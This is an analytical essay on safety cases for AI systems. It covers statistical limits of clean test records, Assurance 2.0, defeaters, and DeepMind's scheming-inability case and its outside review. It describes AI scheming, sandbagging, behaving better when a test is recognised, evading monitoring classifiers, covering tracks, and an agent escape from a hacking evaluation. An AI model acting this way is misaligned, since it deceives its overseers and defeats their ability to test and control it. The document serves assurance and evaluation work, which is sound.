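Even with a good argument behind it, a clean test record supports less than most people expect. Suppose the agent fails each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

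(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. The agent may be far safer, but the tests can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. To support the promised 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean runs. To support the limit of 1 in 10 billion per use, derived in an earlier section from a yearly threshold for severe harm, it would need about 30 billion. If each run takes ten minutes, a thousand computers could finish 300,000 runs in about two days, but 30 billion would take them about 570 years.

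A test this strict also rejects agents that meet the promise. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would fail at least once in 300,000 runs about 95 percent of the time. An agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million to have a 90 percent chance of no failures. The company could instead plan to allow one failure, but the bound would then rise to about 4.7/*n*, so it would need about 474,000 runs.

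The bound also depends on the runs being independent. If testers run 30 tasks 100 times each, they get 3,000 results. But if success depends mostly on the task, the effective sample size is close to 30, and the bound is closer to 10 percent. The 95 percent confidence level accounts only for chance in sampling, not for unrealistic tasks or a script that overlooks breaches.

### How strongly a result supports a claim

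The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the claim's odds before the evidence by this ratio gives its odds afterwards.

Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the claim about the coding agent is true. A test with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 percent. A second, independent test with the same ratio raises them to 25 to 1, or about 96 percent. But if the second test only repeats the first, anyone who knew the first result could have predicted the second, so the second test's ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 83 percent. A company that counts ten near-identical tests as ten pieces of evidence will be much too confident.

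Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. Once a program has passed many tests, passing another is no surprise, so an analysis of its code would add more than another test. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including studies of a model's inner workings, formal proofs and records from real use. For the coding agent, an engineer could read the code of every tool to confirm that its actions go through the permission checker.

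The ratio also depends on which alternative the reviewer compares with the promised rate. An agent with the promised rate would complete 3,000 tasks without a breach 97 percent of the time. An agent that breaches its permissions in 1 task out of 1,000 would do so 5 percent of the time, so the ratio is about 20. But an agent that does so in 1 task out of 10,000 would have a clean record 74 percent of the time. The ratio is then only 1.3, so the test barely helps the reviewer recognise an agent that breaches its permissions ten times as often as promised.

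Confidence can be high after a test even if the test added little to it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a software example with invented probabilities. After the program passes its tests, it is 99.5 percent likely to be correct. Their figures imply that it was already about 98.5 percent likely to be correct before testing. A faulty program would have passed a third of the time, so the likelihood ratio was only about 3.

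Part of the problem in this example is the "oracle", which is how testers decide whether a result is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby make the oracle more reliable by adding a check that the specification is clear enough to test against. A faulty program then passes 13 percent of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5. The coding agent's oracle is the script that reads the logs, so an hour improving that script might help more than another thousand test runs.

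### Assurance 2.0

Likelihood ratios help to weigh individual pieces of evidence, but a reviewer also has to judge the argument as a whole. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter version of the Claims-Arguments-Evidence method for this purpose. It requires a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that its developers have answered objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They can stop working on the case once it meets this standard, even though the standard falls short of certainty.

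The method originally allowed only five kinds of argument step. A developer could make a vague claim precise, divide a claim into parts, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, calculate one value from others, or attach evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby later added a sixth, for refuting a doubt.

Wherever possible, each step must be deductive, so that the upper claim has to be true if everything below it is true. For example, "The agent is safe against hazards A, B and C, so it is safe" is not deductive, because there may be a hazard D. The developer must add the side-claim "A, B and C are the only hazards" and defend it, so that reviewers know where the remaining doubt is.

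Each step also needs a warrant, a stated reason why the lower claims establish the upper one. The warrant is often what Bloomfield and Rushby call a "theory", a separate account, written by experts, of how a method works and what it can show. They borrow an example from Holloway, another safety researcher, in which a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The argument that Tim is a safe driver uses his licence, clean accident record, good reputation and lack of recent trouble in his life. The father might reasonably wonder whether these four points are enough. Under Assurance 2.0, specialists would use accident statistics to write a theory of safe driving by young men, and the case would cite it. The father would then only need to check that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

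For the coding agent, a theory of permission testing would explain how to choose tasks, how to recognise a breach, and when the checker's performance on actions staff have staged predicts its performance on the agent's own attempts. AI developers have few established theories like this to cite, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case found that it cited none from outside. This may be the greatest obstacle to using Assurance 2.0 for AI. Aircraft engineers can cite an accepted account of what a given level of test coverage shows, whereas an AI developer may have to invent both the test and the theory.

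### Whether to put a number on confidence

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, challenge by critics and the risk from remaining doubts. The use of probability is the most disputed.

Confidence in a claim is different from the risk that the claim describes. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and her record shows that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20, people can be 95 percent confident in this one. Similarly, a reviewer could be 80 percent confident that the coding agent's breach rate is at most 1 in 100,000. She would probably be more confident in the weaker claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000.

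Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate such a figure for part of an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but all of them had to hold, so 95 percent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). They doubted that developers could reach this level, especially for judgements about future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

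For the individual estimates, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. They used language models as the experts. Anyone can rerun this procedure, which is an advantage over a private judgement by the developer's staff. But the estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

One example is the claim that a developer would take a dangerous system out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and then switch the system off. Confidence in these steps was estimated at 48, 81 and 56 percent, respectively. Multiplying these figures gives about 22 percent confidence in the whole claim. A more cautious method subtracts the total doubt from 100 percent. It gives zero confidence, because the doubts of 52, 19 and 44 percent add up to more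 than 100.

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both calculations but no longer recommend them for general use. Both make confidence fall as an argument grows, almost regardless of how its parts fit together. In their new method, the formula depends on how the supporting claims relate to one another. The table shows how much this changes the result in their example of three claims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

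| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and they may be related in any way | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before, which raises confidence in the second to 89% and the third to 95% | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the situations | 85% |
| They remove the same doubts, so only the strongest counts | 90% |
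| Each independently removes doubts about the same conclusion | 99.7% |

An assessor who misjudges the relationship can therefore be nearly certain of a claim when the evidence supports only slightly more than 50 percent confidence. In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby are 95 percent confident in a claim because of testing and 90 percent because of code analysis. Together these give 99.5 percent if testing and analysis are independent. They are only 90 percent confident of that, so under the new method they multiply the two figures and get 89.5 percent, which is less than testing gave alone. This seems too pessimistic, because the tests would still justify 95 percent confidence even if testing and analysis overlapped completely.

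Numbers still have advantages over words. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. Numbers can also show where to work first, which in the example of the dangerous system would be detection, at 48 percent. But numbers can also mislead, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the Challenger disaster as an example. Engineers were worried about how the space shuttle's rubber seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of what nobody knew.

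The reviewers of DeepMind's case decided to report the strength of the evidence in words rather than probabilities, because probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but did not find its output directly useful. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case even when the resulting number is hard to believe.

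It seems sensible to give numbers, with bounds, for things people can count, and to use words for judgements about whether a test is realistic. An overall percentage may help the authors find weak points, but it is too fragile to use for deciding whether a gate opens.

### Defeaters and residual doubt

A decision-maker needs to know what could be wrong with the case, whatever the confidence figure. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt the case, and different defeaters need different answers. Some contradict the claim itself. If a customer's logs show five forbidden actions in 1,000 tasks, the promised rate is almost certainly false. Others discredit a piece of evidence. If the log-reading script doesn't recognise one of the commands that delete files, the claim may still be true, but the clean test record no longer supports it.

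A defeater can also be a reason to doubt that sound evidence supports the claim. For example, results from five-minute test tasks may be accurate but provide little evidence about customers' eight-hour jobs. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, and they call one that contradicts the claim a rebutting defeater.

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer attaches the defeater to the part of the argument she doubts. If the developer thinks she is mistaken, it writes a short argument against the defeater and keeps both in the case, so the next person with the same doubt doesn't have to start again. If she is right, the developer has to make a change, such as repairing the script and repeating the tests, adding eight-hour tasks, or narrowing the claim to short jobs.

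Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to look for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. They suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much each could reduce confidence or damage the logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve.

Some defeaters cannot be eliminated. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults but always has some chance of a third. The developer must assess how likely the problem is and how bad it would be. If the risk is small enough, someone can accept it as a residual doubt, and the case must record that decision.

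Small doubts can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby note that ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not. They call a doubt "significant" if it exceeds the limit by itself, and a significant doubt can never be residual. "Minor" doubts are acceptable only while their number and combined risk stay manageable. "Negligible" doubts stay below the limit even when combined.

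DeepMind deserves credit for publishing doubts about its own argument, but its reviewers point out that it did not estimate the risks from those doubts or explain why they were acceptable.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called a Baconian probability, in which 8|10 means that the developer has resolved eight of ten defeaters. The measure does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A single unresolved doubt about whether the tests are realistic may matter more than nine resolved doubts about formatting, and a developer could raise the score by inventing doubts that are easy to resolve.

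### Defeater Cards

A developer can resolve a doubt only if someone has described it properly. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and designed a standard card that meets them. The table below lists the card's fields, filled in for one doubt about the coding agent.

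| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type (such as logical, evidence-based or contextual), version, date, status (such as open, mitigated or residual) | D-01; staged actions; evidence-based; version 1; 3 March; open |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | The checker's miss rate of 1 in 200. Staff wrote the forbidden actions in the test, and the agent's own attempts may be harder to recognise. An outside reviewer raised the doubt. |
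| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | The company assumes that the checker misses real attempts as often as staged ones. If it misses them twice as often, the breach rate doubles. |
| Who? | Automated tools, people and their expertise | A security tester and a statistician; no automated tools |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase | After any change to the model or the checker; possible at every attempt; during testing and use |
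| Where? | Component, operating context | Permission checker; default settings |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | Record the agent's own attempts on isolated computers and replay them to the checker. Have two people label each attempt independently. Rare kinds of attempt may still be missing. |
| Comments | Notes | The reviewer wants to see the results before release. |

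The "How?" part is useful because it puts the doubt next to the proposed remedy. One of the cards that Gohar and colleagues publish in full concerns a drone that must avoid other aircraft while flying beyond its pilot's sight. Its sensors can disagree when something partly hides an obstacle or when clutter interferes with the radar, and the drone may then switch between avoiding the obstacle and ignoring it. The card's remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This could reduce glare, but it is hard to see how it would help with radar clutter, so the card's "open" status seems right.

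Gohar and colleagues admit that developers could still engage in "defeater hacking", leaving out or misclassifying doubts to make a case look robust. For example, a developer could fill in 50 perfect cards about small problems and none about a serious one. The evidence for the cards is also preliminary, because they have been demonstrated on only two systems, a drone and a molecular program made of DNA, and Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how other people use them. Still, trying the cards takes little effort for a safety case that several teams maintain.

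### The coding agent's evidence and doubts

The company can now fill in the last fields of its record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence: product | In 100,000 test tasks, version 4.1 attempted 200 forbidden actions. The checker blocked 199 and missed 1. In a separate test, it missed 50 of 10,000 staged actions. Hired attackers spent two weeks looking for a way past it and found none. |
| Evidence: process | The testers did not build the agent, and they chose the tasks before the first run. Each result carries a digital fingerprint of the version tested. A second engineer reviewed every change to the checker. |
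| Link to the claim | A breach occurs when the agent attempts a forbidden action and the checker misses it. The company therefore multiplies the two rates. |
| Confidence | Allowing for chance, the tests support a rate of at most about 1 in 70,000. They do not yet support 1 in 100,000. |
| Doubt D-01: open | The checker may miss the agent's own attempts more often than staged actions. |
| Doubt D-02: open | The agent may behave better when it recognises a test. The company will compare its attempts in tests with those in staff use. |
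| Doubt D-03: mitigated | The test tasks may be tidier than real work. Half of them now come from projects that customers lent the company, and the agent attempted forbidden actions no more often in those. |
| Doubt D-04: residual | Someone may discover a new attack during the six months. The release board accepts this risk because a published attack that works suspends the claim. |

One completed breach in 100,000 tasks looks like exactly the promised rate. With one failure, however, the upper bound is 4.7/*n*, so this result alone supports only about 1 in 21,000. The company gets a stronger result by testing the two parts separately. Similar calculations put the agent's rate of attempts at no more than about 1 in 445, and the checker's miss rate at no more than about 1 in 158. Multiplying them gives

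1/445 × 1/158 ≈ 1/70,000.

Version 4.1 therefore has to wait until the company either lowers its promise to 1 in 70,000 or improves the checker. If a better checker missed only 30 of the 10,000 staged actions, the same calculation would give about 1 in 109,000, which is within the original promise. Either way, the company first has to settle D-01, because the multiplication is valid only if the checker catches the agent's own attempts as reliably as the staged ones. It also has to settle D-02, because an agent that behaves better in tests would make more forbidden attempts in customers' projects than the 200 the testers counted.

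## Claims that a system is unable to cause harm

The company that sells the coding agent promises only that breaches will be rare. If it could show that the agent can't get past the permission checker, it would no longer have to estimate how often the agent tries. That would be an inability claim, a claim that a system lacks a capability it would need to cause the harm. Developers like inability claims because they can make them without showing what goals a model has or that any safeguard will work.

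The argument needs four premises. For the coding agent, they would be:

1. The agent can complete a forbidden action only if it is able to get past the permission checker.
2. If the agent had this ability, the company's tests would reveal it.
3. The agent fails the tests.
4. Nothing in a customer's setup supplies what the agent lacked in the tests.

If all four are true, the agent cannot complete a forbidden action. But only the third is a test result, and the company has to argue for the other three. The payroll firm made the fourth false when it added a tool whose actions never reach the checker, because the agent could then get past the checker without any skill.

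### A template for hacking ability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, apply the argument to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They support it separately for conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and for novel attacks.

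For conventional attacks, the developer describes who might attack, by what method and against what target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model does not help this person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled type of attacker.

The tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver needs hacking skills to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can score them, since the solver either finds the string or doesn't. To interpret the scores, the developer ideally has non-experts and apprentices attempt the challenges with only internet search. The developer then tests the model, alone or assisting human participants. If the results stay below the apprentices' level, and the developer can defend its choice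 of attackers, tasks and test conditions, it can conclude that the model does not give the non-expert this help.

Goemans and colleagues let the developer start with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This saves a lot of testing, but tasks that are easy for people may not be easy for AI. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempts beat expert human solutions on two machine-learning research challenges. The same model failed every attempt at most of the tests in a set that largely involves noticing and changing a setting in a configuration file. A model could similarly fail at beginners' hacking and still be useful for one step of an advanced attack.

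The template includes several defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know what to test. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the tasks and cooperating with national cybersecurity authorities.

Novel attacks are harder to address because developers can't test for attacks that no one has thought of. The template supports the claim about them with evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, has a policy for revising the safety case, and can quickly take the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim.

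Writing out the missing argument shows that the objection concerns more than notation. It would have to be something like "The developer will notice any new kind of attack and withdraw the model before serious harm occurs." Goemans and colleagues themselves doubt this. Harm could spread faster than monitoring detects it, nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. In the trial described in the previous section, confidence that a developer would withdraw a dangerous system within a week was only about 22 percent. The argument is also no longer about inability, since it allows for the model enabling a new attack and relies on the developer to stop it.

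### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the inability argument to scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes their case, which concerns the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company.

In one branch of the case, Phuong and colleagues claim that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. In the other, they claim that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. Showing that either is missing would therefore be enough.

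They argue that an AI would need stealth by comparing it with employees. Ordinary oversight, they say, has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be equally skilled to do the same. They cite expert consensus to support the need for situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three threats they had in mind: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

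Five tests measure stealth by giving the model a devious goal that it must achieve without raising suspicion. In Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by ignoring the company's rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In Cover Your Tracks, the model must find an opportunity for subversion and then remove the traces. In Classifier Evasion, it must phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. Decision Sabotage tests whether it can sway people's decisions without being caught. The fifth test is Oversight Pattern.

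Most of the eleven tests of situational awareness give the model a task it cannot finish until it changes its own settings. For example, it may have to write an angry email while a filter blocks swear words, or produce a long output when its settings allow only very short ones.

*Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests in 50 attempts at each. Its best result was 42 percent, on a test that required it to give itself access to more tools. It rarely succeeded on three of the stealth tests, but it succeeded about 44 percent of the time on Decision Sabotage and about 35 percent on Oversight Pattern, which was similar to human performance. The case therefore depends mostly on the awareness tests, and Google attributes the low risk of severe harm to the model's limited situational awareness.

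Fifty failed attempts cannot show whether a model is unable to lift its own restrictions or just rarely succeeds. A model that succeeded once in 100 attempts on average would still have about a 60 percent chance of failing all 50. If a company ran that model a million times on similar tasks, it would succeed about 10,000 times. A scheming model might not get that many chances, since people could notice its failed attempts.

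Phuong and colleagues also listed reasons why their case might be wrong. The table sets these beside the answers that the outside reviewers suggest.

| Doubt that DeepMind listed | Reviewers' suggestion |
|---|---|
| The model may have some other superhuman ability, such as writing code that people cannot follow, and so escape oversight. | None listed separately |
| The model may act too fast for its overseers, or have more opportunities than an employee and so need less stealth. | Assume that less stealth is enough, or make a better argument that oversight works for AI agents. |
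| People may oversee AI less closely than employees, especially if it writes large amounts of code. | Argue that oversight will be at least as strong. |
| The developer may have economic reasons not to use strong oversight. | Limit the claim to a setting with specific oversight measures, and don't apply it where they are missing. |
| The tests may be too hard, or too specific to predict real sabotage. | Add tests, or argue that failing these ones is informative. |
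| Poor prompting or tools, recognition of the test, or deliberate underperformance may have lowered the scores. | None listed separately |
| The human scores used for comparison are few and noisy. | None listed separately |

### What the outside reviewers found

Six people reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0, each working about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind explained the top-level claim to them before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers' paper includes no reply from Phuong and colleagues. The top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm at all. The reviewers believed DeepMind worded it this broadly because it assumed that oversight would prevent such harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the case partly depends on safeguards, as the cyber template does for novel attacks.

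DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers first had to decide what the claim meant. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

People under ordinary oversight have caused great damage without exceptional stealth, in at least two cases through a single change that passed ordinary controls. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

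These examples weaken DeepMind's premise, but less than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, and causing such a failure on purpose would take some stealth, because the saboteur would have to know which flaw the checks would miss and keep it from looking suspicious. But CrowdStrike's update shows that a single bad change can do severe harm, so a saboteur may not need to deceive overseers for long or be as skilled as the best humans.

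DeepMind also gives little support for its claims about oversight and awareness. It cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. One of the two sources it cites as evidence that situational awareness is necessary also discusses alignment failures that don't require it, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it.

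The reviewers rated how strongly the tests support each step from the test results to the claim about deployment.

| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters. | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests. | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment. | Weak | Weak |

The awareness tests get the lower rating because they resemble one another. Nine of the eleven require the model to realise that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers treat the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. Among the stealth tests, only Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion provide much support for DeepMind's claim, while the results on Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern count slightly against it. The weak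 rating for the awareness tests is probably the most damaging of the six, since the case depends mostly on situational awareness.

The reviewers also doubted that the model would be as limited in deployment as it was in the tests. A deployed agent may get details of its surroundings from its instructions, internal documents or memory of earlier sessions, so it may need less ability to work them out. An agent's setup can also make it stealthier, for example when it combines many steps that each look innocent. The reviewers complained that DeepMind tested only the language model and not the system around it. This is somewhat overstated, because DeepMind gave the model software that helped it plan and reflect. But a one-session test can't measure what an agent would learn over months.

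In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a researcher runs an agent in a test environment that mistakenly has a privileged account and open internet access. The agent copies passwords to an outside computer and establishes itself there. It would need to be good at hacking and long-term planning, while stealth and situational awareness would help but not be essential. Less than three months after the review appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Unlike the agent in the scenario, they had to get around restrictions, but the incident makes the scenario harder to dismiss.

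The review ends with three counter-cases, which are arguments that DeepMind's conclusion has not been established, not that severe harm will occur.

- **The evaluations cannot support the claim.** DeepMind did not rule out that the model underperformed on purpose, the tests are narrow, and tests of behaviour alone cannot provide the assurance that such a serious danger demands. The reviewers write that safety engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion when severe harm is possible.
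- **Human oversight may not work as assumed.** DeepMind does not describe who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can switch it off. Reviewers also get tired and learn to trust a system that is usually right.
- **Testing the product is not enough.** Results for one version may not apply to the next, and a model used inside the company might tamper with the software that tests it.

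The one-in-a-billion standard would rule out almost any inability claim based on testing, because meeting it would take about three billion trials without a failure. That may be appropriate for deciding whether to give a model control of critical systems, but it is severe for a research paper. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. They acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

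They also praise DeepMind's clear top-level claim, its thoughtful tests and its decision to release those tests publicly, and they consider its safety case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. Most developers have published nothing that outsiders could examine in this much detail.

### When a model can do more than its tests show

A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability. Developers call getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation." Elicitation can fall short because the evaluators did not try hard enough, or because the model was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Either would undermine the premise that the tests would reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one.

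A more common problem is that evaluators don't try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues want them to improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, and train the model on relevant examples, using a separate set of practice tasks, until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. Someone independent should then read the records of individual attempts. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. A government, for example, may have private data on security flaws and could use it to train the model better than the evaluators did. The developer can allow for this by setting the danger threshold well below the level of ability that would be dangerous.

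Sandbagging is harder to detect because different prompts may not help if the model is trying to fail. Goemans and colleagues' main proposed test is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of success. Suppose a model solves 5 of 100 hacking challenges, then 60 after brief training on solutions to other challenges. Brief training could hardly have taught it that much, so it probably had most of the skill already. A sandbagging model could stay at 5 only by resisting the training, which Goemans and colleagues think would require a sudden, large jump in capabilities. They suggest looking for evidence against such a jump in how performance grows across a family of models.

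Even if the score rises only from 5 to 8, the developer can't be sure that the model lacks the skill. The examples may teach a method that doesn't suit the model, or the model may learn the examples without applying them to new challenges.

Comparing successive models could also help detect sandbagging. Google DeepMind ran the same stealth tests on Gemini 3 Pro and found that it did much worse on Oversight Pattern than the Gemini 2.5 models. The cause may well be innocent, such as a change in how the newer model approaches the task. But when a generally more capable model loses an ability its predecessor showed, evaluators should find out why before counting the lower score as evidence of inability.

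Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs that it failed on purpose. DeepMind found that 99.98 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85 percent appeared informative about the model's output. A model could still write sensible-looking reasoning that leaves out the decisive step. DeepMind also warns that reading a model's reasoning could stop being useful if models start to reason less legibly.

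In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that models of the time could sandbag. That assumption looks less certain now. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models sometimes correctly recognise that a scenario is a test, and typically behave more safely when they do. Those scenarios measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, so this behaviour is not sandbagging. But the ability to recognise tests is part of what a model would need to sandbag.

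Sandbagging is a particular problem for DeepMind's case because the case tests for situational awareness, which sandbagging requires. A model without situational awareness would fail the tests, but so might a model with enough of it to recognise that failing is to its advantage. The reviewers point out that DeepMind used no technique to rule this out. The pattern of scores offers some reassurance, because a model underperforming to look harmless would probably not have swayed people's decisions undetected in 44 percent of its attempts. The model could still have hidden only some of its abilities, so training it on successful examples would have been a better check than the scores alone.

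### How inability claims expire

A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability is usually trying to strengthen that ability in the next model. Planning, understanding other people's thinking and knowing its own surroundings make an agent both more useful and better at scheming. An inability claim therefore needs a short validity period. Phuong and colleagues expected their case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers object that they did not tie this period to a measurable limit.

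AI models have improved at hacking quickly enough to nearly exhaust a set of tests. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of its 12 hardest challenges, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. This put Gemini 3 Pro past DeepMind's alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. DeepMind still concluded that the model had not reached the danger level, partly because it solved none of 13 new challenges that simulate entire attacks.

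DeepMind had good reason to add the new challenges. The old ones tested single steps, and the company had commissioned harder ones because it expected these to become inadequate. But 13 failures are weak evidence of inability. Even if the new challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to complete one attack in five would fail all 13 about 5 percent of the time. A developer could also maintain an inability claim indefinitely by writing harder tests whenever a model passes the old ones. To prevent this, it should state before testing which score would make it withdraw the claim.

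OpenAI can no longer claim that Astra, its most capable model, is unable to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues published a template for such claims in November 2024, with an example about whether a model could help a non-expert perform like an apprentice. In September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity because it can find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step human guidance. Nobody can argue that a model with this ability is safe to release because it is incapable of harm, so OpenAI has to rely on safeguards, access restrictions and evidence about how the model behaves.

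An inability claim can also become false even if the model doesn't change. If someone writes better software for running agents, or publishes training examples that bring out a hidden skill, the model's earlier failure on a test no longer shows what people can do with it. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer who releases a model's weights needs an especially cautious case, because it cannot take back the copies if the claim turns out to be false.

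The claim about scheming held up longer than the one about hacking. DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests, and did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. DeepMind relied on these results when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Its own experts considered severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The same tendency would be much more worrying in a model that passed the tests.

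In November 2025, DeepMind treated these tests as exploratory and had no explicit rule for what to do if a model passed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". A model reaches this level when the company can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without additional safeguards. DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from use inside the company. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

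If a model falls below all of the framework's levels, DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. This makes the inability argument a company rule, so a mistaken test result could let a dangerous model through. The framework requires a safety case only for models that reach its higher, "critical" levels, so for models below them nobody has to make a new argument that the tests would have revealed the ability. It also requires the assessment before a model's first external release, although the scheming that Phuong and colleagues describe could begin as soon as staff use the model. DeepMind says it assesses risks throughout development "as appropriate", but a fixed assessment before internal use would address this danger better.

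## Claims that a capable system will not cause harm

OpenAI's Astra can do serious damage, so the case for releasing it rests partly on an alignment claim, the claim that a system capable of harm will not try to cause it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the company's "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. Developers also use external restrictions, such as monitoring and isolation, to limit the harm if the alignment claim is false.

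*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that an inability claim avoids "the harder problem of proving alignment directly". The company that sells the coding agent has already encountered this problem as doubt D-02. An agent that always respects its user's permissions and one that does so only when it recognises a test can produce the same clean record.

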